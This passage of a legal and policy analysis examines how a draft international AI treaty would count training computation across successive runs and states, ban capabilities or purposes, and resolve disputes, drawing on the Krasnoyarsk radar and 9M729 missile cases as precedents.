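Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a whitelist, and the draft's definition of methods includes data generation. The Technical Body could therefore leave distillation from large models off the list, or allow it only from named teachers. This seems better than adding the compute used to generate the data to the student's total, because that compute depends on the teacher's size and not on its quality. Two teachers of 400 billion parameters would add the same 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP even if one were much better than the other.

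### Another developer, another state

Now suppose A publishes its model after the main run, a company in State C trains it further with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and a company in State D then trains the result with another 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The final model has had 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP of training, but no state has conducted or permitted a run above either ceiling.

Under the Commission's rough test, somebody who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The original here used 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is 3 × 10^23, and neither C's company nor D's would take on those duties. Their work would not count towards A's total either, since they were not acting on A's behalf. A single modifier could add 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the model's total to 1.19 × 10^24, without taking on a developer's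 duties.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model below the systemic-risk level. C's company would then qualify, because not knowing the total lowers its threshold by a factor of nine. The practical effect in Europe is small, because a modifier that qualifies has to write documentation and a copyright policy for its own changes, and the Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

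The Commission made the one-third test relative because a given change to a large model takes more computation than the same change to a small one. But a relative limit on training would permit the largest additions to the most heavily trained models, which is another reason the test would suit a treaty badly. DeepSeek-V3 could receive another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven times what the draft's flat post-training ceiling allows.

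A treaty could instead attribute the whole total to whoever pushes the model past the threshold. In this example that is State D, whose company crosses it a quarter of the way through its round. The company may not know how much training the model had already received, and a small laboratory that added 10^21 to a model already at 9.995 × 10^23 would be in breach. The rule is fair only if every developer who publishes or sells a model has to state its running total. California avoids this problem by regulating only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computation. That protects small laboratories, but in a treaty it would let a group of states divide a forbidden run among themselves.

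Charging every contributor would prevent that, but it would make A answer for whatever strangers did to a model it had lawfully published. The general law of state responsibility offers a middle course. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts statements of international law, set out the rules in 2001. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another commit a breach is responsible for helping, and under Article 47, several states can each be responsible for the same wrongful act. Both rules apply only if someone has committed a breach, so if C's and D's rounds are both lawful, A has not helped anyone commit one.

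The treaty itself must therefore define a shared run as one run. Article VIII of the draft, which covers research, has suitable wording. It bars states from assisting banned research by funding it, hosting it, supplying chips for it or facilitating collaboration. Copying that list into Article IV, on training, would be an obvious improvement. The treaty would still need to specify who must report a joint project. In Europe, the consortium's coordinator usually does so, but the Commission decides case by case.

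### State A's total under four rules

If A carried out all three rounds itself and used the older model's text, its total depends on the rule as follows.

| Rule | State A's total (FLOP) | Against the ceiling of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Count each run separately | 9 × 10^23 for the largest | 10% under |
| Add later training of the same model | 1.06 × 10^24 | 6% over |
| Also add the generation of private training text | 1.22 × 10^24 | 22% over |
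| Also add the older model's own training | more than 10^25 | more than ten times over |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, and both states could agree on all of it, so whether A broke the treaty depends only on the choice of rule.

The rule that adds later training to the total is the best of the four. It follows what happens to the parameters, and a developer can keep the running total fairly easily. It puts A only 6 per cent over the ceiling, and the results of different counting methods can differ by more than that, so the rule would not settle the case by itself. A passes the ceiling a quarter of the way through its last round, at the same moment as its post-training passes 10^23, so B would not need to argue about which of the two ceilings applies.

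### Proving that the pieces belong together

Even with a clear rule, B has to show that the pieces of training belong to the same run. Shared parameters are the best evidence. If a later round began with the parameters that the main run produced, it continued that run, whatever A called it. Saved checkpoints may be able to show this, if the tribunal can trust them. They would not reveal distillation, because a student model does not inherit its teacher's parameters. B would instead have to find the text the teacher generated or records of its production.

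Control matters when several organisations take part. If one ministry paid for all three rounds and held the parameters throughout, hiring three contractors should make no difference. The Commission likewise looks at who controls a model's parameters when it decides who has modified the model. This test is useful where a customer orders fine-tuning through a developer's online service and never holds the parameters.

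Timing is weaker evidence. A week between rounds suggests that the developer planned them together, but a year between them proves little, because a cheat might wait that long to avoid suspicion and an honest developer might simply have had a new idea.

A budget or schedule that listed all three rounds before the first began would be direct evidence of intent. The training settings might also reveal a plan. Developers usually shrink the size of each adjustment to the parameters as a run approaches its end, which lets the model settle. A run that stopped while the adjustments were still large looks unfinished. An expert for A could correctly answer that some developers deliberately leave a model in this state so that they can choose later whether to continue.

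A tribunal should not need proof of intent to count several pieces of training as one run if a single developer trained the same parameters throughout. The model is equally capable whether or not anyone planned the pieces together, and requiring proof of a plan would reward states that keep few records. If different developers did the training, the tribunal should require proof of knowledge or a common plan, because otherwise it would punish developers for what others did before or after them. Intent could still affect the penalty in both cases.

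### Good faith and clear notice

If the treaty has no rule for adding rounds together, B will ask the tribunal to find one by interpreting the text. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules of interpretation. Article 31 requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. China is a party to the convention. The United States is not, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

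B would argue that the draft is meant to stop states from training ever more capable models, and that allowing unlimited rounds of training would make the ceiling meaningless. B could also use the drafting history, which Article 32 lets a tribunal consult when the text is ambiguous. Scher and colleagues wrote of "total training FLOP". Their commentary also suggests that they meant the post-training ceiling only for older models. If so, only the general ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cover a new model's later training.

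The text supports A because the draft treats post-training as a run of its own. The drafters plainly considered evasion, since they banned the splitting of chips and restricted research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. A can argue that they would have explicitly banned successive rounds too if they had wanted to. The International Law Commission's articles also support A. Under Article 15, a series of acts can amount to one breach, but only where the rule defines the series as wrongful in aggregate. The International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist.

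A might go further and claim that a tribunal must always read limits on a state's freedom narrowly. The court rejected this old argument as a general rule in 2009, in a dispute over Costa Rica's navigation rights on the San Juan River.

The better reason to favour A is that developers should have fair warning of what is prohibited. Under Article XII of the draft, a state may resort to sabotage or military force on credible evidence of a violation, and in an emergency it may do so before trying anything milder. If the meaning of "training run" is left open, B could bomb a data centre based on its own reading and defend that reading afterwards. A rule with such consequences should be clear to a developer before it starts work. The treaty's members can clarify the definition quite easily, because the Technical Body may propose changes to technical definitions without a full amendment, subject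 to a veto by the United States or China.

The inspectors' conduct could also settle what counts as one run. Article 31 requires a tribunal to consider how the parties have applied a treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. If inspectors had approved later rounds one at a time for years without asking for a running total, B would struggle to argue that everyone had always understood the rounds to be one run.

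Under the current draft, A should therefore win on this point if it reported each later round honestly and the inspectors approved it. But if A planned all three rounds from the beginning and told the inspectors about only one, B could argue that A's figure of 9 × 10^23 was false when A submitted it, because Article IV requires a state to estimate the total FLOP it will use before training starts. That would be a simpler case for a tribunal than a dispute about the treaty's purpose.

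## Can a treaty ban a capability rather than an amount of computation?

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a substitute for a limit on what models can do. If a treaty banned the capability itself, State B would have to prove what State A's model can do instead of how many operations A's chips performed. How hard that is depends largely on how the treaty words the ban.

### What a judge would have to find

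The MIRI draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as any AI so superhuman in cognitive performance "that it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No experiment could safely confirm that a model meets this definition. Because of the word "successfully", the answer also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how well power grids are defended and what money and machines the AI can reach. Experts who agreed about the model itself could therefore still disagree about whether it is ASI. The definition helps explain the treaty's purpose, but it is hard to imagine a tribunal applying it to an actual model in time.

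Article I goes further and bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI". A judge would have to decide how much closer a run brought its developers to ASI, although nobody knows where that threshold lies. Read broadly, the phrase could cover A's declared run even if both inspectors had approved it. But the sentence ends with "as described in this Agreement", and the draft spells out dangerous activities in Articles IV to IX. A would argue, probably correctly, that an activity counts only if one of those articles restricts it. The ban on advancing toward ASI would then add nothing to the limit on computation. Article VIII uses the same phrase for research, but the vague standard is much more usable there because a division of the Technical Body classifies projects and answers researchers' questions in advance.

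The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A judge could apply this definition, because experts can give two models the same tests. The definition moves with the leading models, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and that number is fixed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the fixed number because the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. Comparing models doesn't measure danger, though, since some model is always the most advanced, whether or not it is dangerous. A treaty could instead name a reference model and ban any new model that beats it on a listed set of tests.

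Parts of AI companies' safety policies are easier for a court to apply because they describe specific tasks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", using tools but no human help. Inspectors could set this task on copies of real systems. Success would prove the ability, but a model that failed might still have it, because the testers might not have got the best out of the model. A treaty would also have to specify how many systems count as "many" and list what counts as "hardened".

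Some thresholds measure a model against the technology of an earlier year. OpenAI's lower, "High" level for biological weapons depends on whether the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a well-funded weapons team that would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the AI of 2023. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team manage without that specialist. A judge in 2030 would have to work out what people could do years earlier, without the newer AI they had since become used to.

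Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, so overall progress is ninefold. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, making it 81-fold. To apply this second test, a court would have to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and chips. Even then, its finding would cover a year of a company's work, and the court could not say which training run broke the rule.

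*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, quotes a US bill on reporting AI incidents that covers a model that "has demonstrated the ability" to materially accelerate or automate AI research. It is easier to prove that a model meets this wording, because a demonstration has a date and leaves records. But a developer who never looks for the ability may never see it demonstrated, so a treaty that used this wording would also need to require testing.

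### A state that did not foresee the result

Suppose the treaty bans models that can break into critical systems unaided, and A's run, which both inspectors approved, unexpectedly produces one. Whether A has broken the treaty depends on exactly what A promised.

If A promised *not to produce* such a model, it is in breach. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state's intention or carelessness matters only if the obligation makes it relevant. A could plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance impossible. But A chose to train the model, and the plea fails if a state has accepted the risk.

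Scher and colleagues want a rule that covers capabilities developed by accident. They contrast their draft with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people and does not try to stop anyone from making one by accident. Under their rule, however, a state that cannot predict what a training run will produce can be sure of complying only by not training at all, and one that discovers it has broken the rule by accident has a reason to keep quiet.

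If A promised *not to attempt* to develop ASI, A has not broken its promise, because it did not intend to develop it. Article I also includes this duty, since a party must not "seek to develop" ASI. The duty is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with sixteen chips and a website promising superintelligence might break it, while a large, careless developer with no such aim would not.

The draft partly closes this gap by treating excess computation as proof of intent. Development that breaks the limits in Article IV without the Technical Body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If B proved its figure of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the tribunal would have to assume that A was pursuing superintelligence, even though A's model would probably be weaker than many that anyone can already download. This matters because Article XII allows sabotage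 and military force against activities "aimed at" developing artificial superintelligence.

If A promised *to stop when tests reveal the ability*, A has done nothing wrong until it learns of the result. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends rules of this kind, in which measurable capability levels trigger set responses. The judge would have to find out what A knew, when, and what it did next. The duty should also cover what A ought to have known, or A would benefit from not testing. In a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice likewise held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns of a serious risk of it, or should normally have learned of it.

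OpenAI's framework contains such a duty. When a model reaches a Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary.

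A treaty's ban should apply when a state cannot rule out that its model has the prohibited capability, not only when the capability is proven, because a state that waits for proof may keep training in the meantime. This rule would also stop some harmless runs.

OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework as its models approached thresholds that mostly date from 2023. A company may revise its own policy, but a treaty should not let a state redefine a threshold it is about to cross, or decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume training.

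Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, the Technical Body makes those decisions. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause in "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers them safe. A tribunal could then ask whether the Technical Body had issued an order and whether A had obeyed it, and would not have to define "worrisome" itself. The weak point is again the Council veto, which the United States or China could use to cancel an order against itself.

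Promises to halt are also fragile when only one developer makes them. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises that, if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant. Anthropic explains that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good reason to put the duty to halt in a treaty that binds everyone.

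### Why the drafters chose computation

The drafters settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can forecast quite well how a model's average error in predicting the next token will fall as they add computation, but they cannot tell from that forecast which tasks the model will manage. They find that out by testing the model once it exists.

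Under a capability ban, A's engineers therefore cannot know whether they may start a run, whereas they can estimate its FLOP from their plans. Discovering the breach afterwards is also not enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive monitoring.

The argument is strongest for runs larger than any before. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have dozens of earlier models for comparison and could predict fairly well what a run with familiar methods would produce. New methods would make that prediction less reliable, but they would also change how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of computation could be. A limit on computation still has one clear advantage, because a state can know in advance whether it is complying.

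The choice of a computation threshold still depends on a guess about capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four of them set thresholds, with outright bans on training starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The MIRI draft has the lowest threshold, and A's run would be below the other three even on B's figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. The treaty's drafters can measure computation reasonably well but know very little about how much of it is dangerous.

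### Tools, later training and late discoveries

Suppose A's model cannot break into computer systems by itself, but succeeds when a user connects it to software for scanning networks and running code. Connecting the tools changes no parameters, so it is not a training run under the MIRI draft. Yet the draft defines AI as a "computational system", which could well include the tools. A state might then develop a banned system without training anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing computation thresholds don't address this, because they don't count the abilities a model gains while people are using it.

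OpenAI's cyber threshold partly solves the problem by referring to a "tool-augmented model". A treaty would also have to say which tools. If it covered every tool that might ever exist, A could never be sure of complying. A fairer rule would require A to test the model with the tools a capable user could obtain at the time, and to repeat the tests when much better tools appeared. Anyone who connected a new tool, knowing what it would make possible, should be responsible for the result.

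A model may gain a prohibited ability after release, through someone else's training. Suppose State A publishes a harmless model and a company in State C then trains it to attack networks. A ban on producing such models would make State C responsible, and perhaps only State C. A duty to halt would achieve little, because State A has already finished its training and cannot recall the copies.

The treaty could prevent this by testing what a model can easily become. Before publication, inspectors would train a copy for the banned task, using perhaps one per cent of the original computation. For A's model that would be 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the draft's reporting threshold. If the copy gained the ability, A could keep using the model under supervision but could not publish it. A would then be responsible for a risk it could have discovered, and C for what it did with the model. No such test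 could cover every kind of later training, so a state that passed it honestly should not be liable for everything others do with its model.

*Someone discovers the ability a year later.* Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could make an old AI perform much better on an important test. If this happened to A's model, B would say the model had violated the ban since the day A finished training it. A would reply that a model has an ability only if somebody knows how to bring it out.

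B has the better argument if the treaty bans the result, since the parameters are the same as they were a year ago. But the tribunal can separate the breach from its consequences. A should have to secure the model and stop using the ability at once, while its innocence would count against any penalty for the previous year. If the treaty instead imposes a duty to halt, A's obligations would begin with the discovery. In both cases the experts would have to test the original model with the new prompts but without newer tools, or they could mistake a recent ability for an old one.

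### Computation first, then a test

A treaty can combine the two kinds of rule by using the amount of computation to decide which models inspectors must test and the test results to decide what the state may do next. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping computation thresholds as a "pre-screen" of this sort.

Suppose the Technical Body had to carry out fixed tests every five days on every run above 10^23 FLOP. A's run would qualify on either state's figures, so their dispute over utilisation would not affect whether it had to be tested. If the test on day ten revealed a banned ability and A trained until day twenty, A would be in breach whether the run used 9 × 10^23 or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The tribunal would need the test result, the date A received it, and proof that training continued, but not evidence of what A expected when it began.

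Models below the trigger for testing would not be tested, including some that had learned from a much stronger model. Testers can also find only the abilities they think to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), conclude from this second weakness that test results should not be the primary trigger for a pause. They would instead trigger a pause at a set amount of computation, and use test results to adjust that amount over time. Article XIII of the MIRI draft gives tests a similar role in revising its thresholds.

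A treaty can combine a fixed ceiling on computation with capability tests for runs below it. The ceiling would guard against dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the tests would catch known ones. A test result could also lead to a milder response than a secret run far above the ceiling would. For automated AI research, Fist and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold should lead to incentives for companies to move resources away from the riskiest work. A tribunal could order a similar measure on evidence that would not justify an attack.

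Even if A passed every test, the dispute over its total computation would remain, because the ceiling would still apply. The EU lets a developer above its threshold argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A treaty meant to prevent unforeseen dangers should not let test results excuse a run above the ceiling, because they provide little evidence about dangers nobody tested for. Test results should still affect the penalty. If B proved that A had exceeded the ceiling by 40 per cent, but the model had proved harmless in every test, the tribunal could order tighter monitoring of A's next run without treating A as a state that had tried to build a superintelligence.

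## What if the purpose of a run decides whether it is permitted?

State A could accept State B's figure of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, admit that its model is capable, and reply that it was building a tool for hospitals. Some treaty rules would make that a good defence. The tribunal would then have to judge the purpose of the training run, which nobody can measure or establish directly by testing the model.

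### Medicine, cars and safety tests

Article IV of the MIRI draft includes exceptions based on purpose, which can lift the ceiling for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The head of the Technical Body can add anything else they deem safe. An exempt run below the ceiling can have a presumption of approval.

Article VIII, on research, works differently. It encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, but only if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Suppose a hospital's engineers, who only want to help doctors, find a way to train a model on long patient records with much less computation, and their method works for every language model. Their work would be restricted despite its purpose, because the draft restricts research that dramatically cuts the computation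 needed for general-purpose AI. The draft also lists "scientific discovery" as a specific application, but a model that could make discoveries across the sciences would be very general.

Restricted research is either Controlled, which may continue if the Technical Body can review it, or Banned. Scher and colleagues evidently expect restricted research to be hard to identify from outside. Article IX provides for American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". An auditor who had spent a year in a laboratory would be a useful witness to what its staff did, but a less useful one to their purpose.

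The drafters' precedent for restricting research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made "all data concerning" the manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, whatever the author's motives. The law could restrict research by subject alone because bomb design is a fairly distinct subject. Medical and non-medical ways of training a neural network are not comparably distinct.

### The same code on the same chips

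A medical language model has to learn language before it can learn medicine. All the freely downloadable medical papers would fill only a small part of A's 1.5 trillion tokens, so most of the text in a run that size would have to be general. A's engineers would use the same training code as for a chatbot, and the resulting model would discuss medicine well and most other subjects nearly as well. A's claim that it had built a medical tool and B's claim that it had built a general model would both be true.

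The safety of an exemption for self-driving depends on how developers build driving models. A driving model can take in camera images and put out only steering and braking commands, and exempting that kind seems safer. But in 2024 the driverless-taxi company Waymo described an experimental driving model that it had built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If developers come to prefer that approach, the exemption could cover the training of a general model.

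Safety evaluation is the most awkward of the three. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators sometimes train a copy of it to do so. An attacker would use the same code for the same immediate purpose, but would keep the copy afterwards instead of deleting it.

The hardware doesn't show a run's purpose either. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. It draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell permitted uses from prohibited ones and by how closely each technology is tied to ordinary industry. A large data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but its use is as ambiguous as that of a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological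 weapons. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to look at the work itself, which would also reveal how a laboratory runs its most valuable process.

### Sorting work by its effect

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), Dean and Larsen face the same problem inside AI companies. They want companies to slow down by moving chips from capabilities research to other work, and to publish how they divide their computation, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computation, while serving customers takes 51 per cent.

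Dean and Larsen's dividing line ignores motive. They count computation as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. That includes experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little, as long as nobody can classify work with large effects on capabilities as non-capabilities work. To check this, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, sampled at random in proportion to their computation, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

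This works better for a tribunal than asking about purpose, because it gives an answer in mixed cases. It also covers work whose role changes later. For example, answering customers' questions is harmless in itself, but a company may then train on the answers, so Dean and Larsen would mark that part separately.

But the rule is too strict for a treaty with exceptions. Training a medical model on general text has some positive effect on general capabilities, so A's exemption would disappear. The rule is also too loose for a treaty with a fixed ceiling. Dean and Larsen believe strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell whether a company has slowed down. But if a company ran 500,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, 6 per cent of two weeks' computation would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or fourteen times the draft's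 ceiling.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union spent six years arguing about the purpose of a single radar station. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each country left itself largely open to the other's missiles, so that neither would feel safe in striking first. A large radar that warns of an attack may also help guide the missiles that intercept it, so in Article VI the two countries agreed to place any future early-warning radars only along the periphery of their territory, facing outward. A radar there can see an attack coming but contributes little to defending the interior.

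An agreed statement attached to the treaty capped the power of large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, but exempted those whose purpose was to track objects in space or check compliance with arms treaties. The exempt radars could be built anywhere and face in any direction.

American analysts found the radar in July 1983, according to a declassified CIA report. It stood near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. The radar's orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for watching satellites, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*.

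President Reagan's first report to Congress on Soviet compliance, in January 1984, called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and the next report, a year later, dropped the qualifier. Reagan (1987), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, based the finding on the radar's "siting, orientation, and capability" and judged that its designers had meant it primarily to detect and track missiles. In May 1987 the House of Representatives voted 416 to 0 for a resolution calling the radar a violation. Several prominent supporters of arms control agreed, and their view counts for more than the vote because they had no wish to discredit the treaty.

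In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three Democratic members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spend four hours at the site with their advisers. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they brought back about 1,000 photographs, two hours of videotape and samples of the concrete. They found shoddy work, no reinforcement against a nuclear blast, and at least two years of construction left. They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The State Department replied that nothing they had found changed its view.

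The visitors had good evidence that the radar probably could not direct a missile defence in wartime. But the siting rule applied to early-warning radars with or without blast-proof walls, and this radar's location was not in doubt. The words "at this time" had some basis in the treaty, because Article VI restricts the parties' freedom to "deploy" such radars, and a half-finished radar is arguably not deployed. The treaty expressly covers parts of a missile defence that are still under construction, but that clause does not mention early-warning radars. A tribunal should still have rejected the argument. These radars take years to build, and the siting rule was useful mainly because it would give the other country years of warning, which would have been lost if the tribunal had waited until the radar was switched on.

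The Soviet government made a counter-accusation, which six of its most senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, set out in a confidential paper for the leadership (Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues, 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*). The United States had put a new phased-array radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England, and neither place is on the periphery of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising warning radars that already stood there. The complaint was more serious than Washington allowed, because Article VII permits the modernisation of missile defences and their components, and a warning radar is neither. The better American argument is that Article VI applied only to future deployments, and both stations were older than the treaty.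 But a new radar at an old station might still count as a future deployment, so a tribunal might have ruled against both countries.

By the end of 1986, Soviet officials had privately accepted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke Article VI because its antenna faced inward, but in public they offered a series of bargains. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction in October 1987, but Reagan's report noted that only interior work remained, so nobody outside could tell whether it had stopped. The following summer, Moscow offered to take the radar down if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

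The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988) records the last technical defence, made in Geneva on 31 October 1988. A Soviet expert named Sidorov listed six features that he said ruled out early warning. The radar could not process large amounts of data in real time, cope with deliberate interference, or pass data on to a warning system in real time. It used signals typical of space-tracking radars, and had neither a shelter against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion nor its own power supply. Sidorov said that fixing the last two defects would require an entirely new radar. Yet he also estimated that converting the existing one to early warning would take about three years, which implies that it could do the job without the shelter or its own power supply. The features he relied on were mostly computers and other equipment that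 could be changed later, unlike the radar's location and the direction of its antenna.

A year later, in September 1989, Shevardnadze told James Baker, the US secretary of state, that the station was an early-warning radar after all and that his government would dismantle it. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

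A tribunal could have reached the same conclusion by 1984 or 1985. The radar's location and orientation were visible from space and did not change. The exemption for space tracking made the radar's purpose relevant, but the tribunal could have judged that from what a radar of this type, facing this way, does well, without knowing what anyone in Moscow had been thinking.

That was fortunate, because the American guess about Soviet thinking was probably wrong. Reagan's report suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon gives a more mundane explanation, taken from a book by two former Soviet experts. A lawful site for the same coverage, such as Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and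 the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper. Krepon writes that the space-tracking explanation was "not entirely false", since the radar could also follow satellites. The siting rule gave the right answer without any finding about Soviet intent. If the treaty had required proof that the Soviet Union meant to build a forbidden defence, the tribunal might have acquitted it or convicted it on a false theory.

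### The range of the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, of testing a cruise missile in that range. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

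Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018. He said Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could have been lawful on its own, because the treaty let a country fire a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft any distance from a fixed test launcher on land, and it did not ban ground-launched missiles with a true range below 500 kilometres.

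The United States said it had given Russia details in private, including the coordinates of the tests. It did not publish the tracking data, which would have shown how well it could watch Russian test ranges. Russia denied the charge throughout and complained that Washington had never produced its proof.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and canister for the 9M729 missile near Moscow. A Russian general said the 9M729 was an improved version of an older missile, and that its maximum range was 480 kilometres, ten less than the older missile's, because its warhead was heavier. The United States and its main allies did not attend, and the United States maintained that displaying a missile cannot establish how far it flies.

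Washington was right about that. Under the INF Treaty, a cruise missile's range was how far its standard design could fly before running out of fuel. The useful evidence would therefore have been the size of the fuel tank, the engine's fuel consumption, or a supervised flight with a full tank, and the display offered none of these. But the Americans might have done better to attend and ask for them, since a refusal would have strengthened their case.

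NATO's foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated the treaty. All 29 members supported the statement, but many governments depended on American intelligence, so these were not 29 separate findings. The Dutch government's position is stronger evidence, because it told its parliament that it had confirmed the missile's development from its own sources. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia then suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August.

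The strongest of Russia's three counter-accusations concerned a missile-defence base in Romania and another under construction in Poland. The bases use the Mk 41 launcher, which American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles that fly well over 1,000 kilometres. The treaty banned launchers as well as missiles. The United States answered that it had never tested the land-based version with a cruise missile, and that this version lacked the software and equipment to fire one. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the American military launched a cruise missile from a Mk 41 on land, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said that this launcher was not configured like those in Romania. The test showed that Russia had not invented the problem. It did not prove that the Romanian base broke the treaty, but an inspection of the base might have settled that question.

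The other two complaints were weaker. Russia argued that the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests resembled banned missiles, and that armed drones fitted the definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that the treaty allowed such targets, and that a drone returns to base while a cruise missile does not.

If the United States had given a tribunal its tracking data, the judges could have decided the case by checking how far the missile flew when fired from the fixed launcher and whether the mobile launcher fired the same type of missile. They could have ruled soon after the 2014 accusation, before Russia had deployed many of the missiles. Without the data, they could not have found a breach, but they would also have had no reason to accept the figure of 480 kilometres. Inspectors could have produced new evidence by choosing a missile at random from a deployed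 unit and flying it until the fuel ran out. But the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and neither country proposed such a flight.

### Where the comparison with training fails

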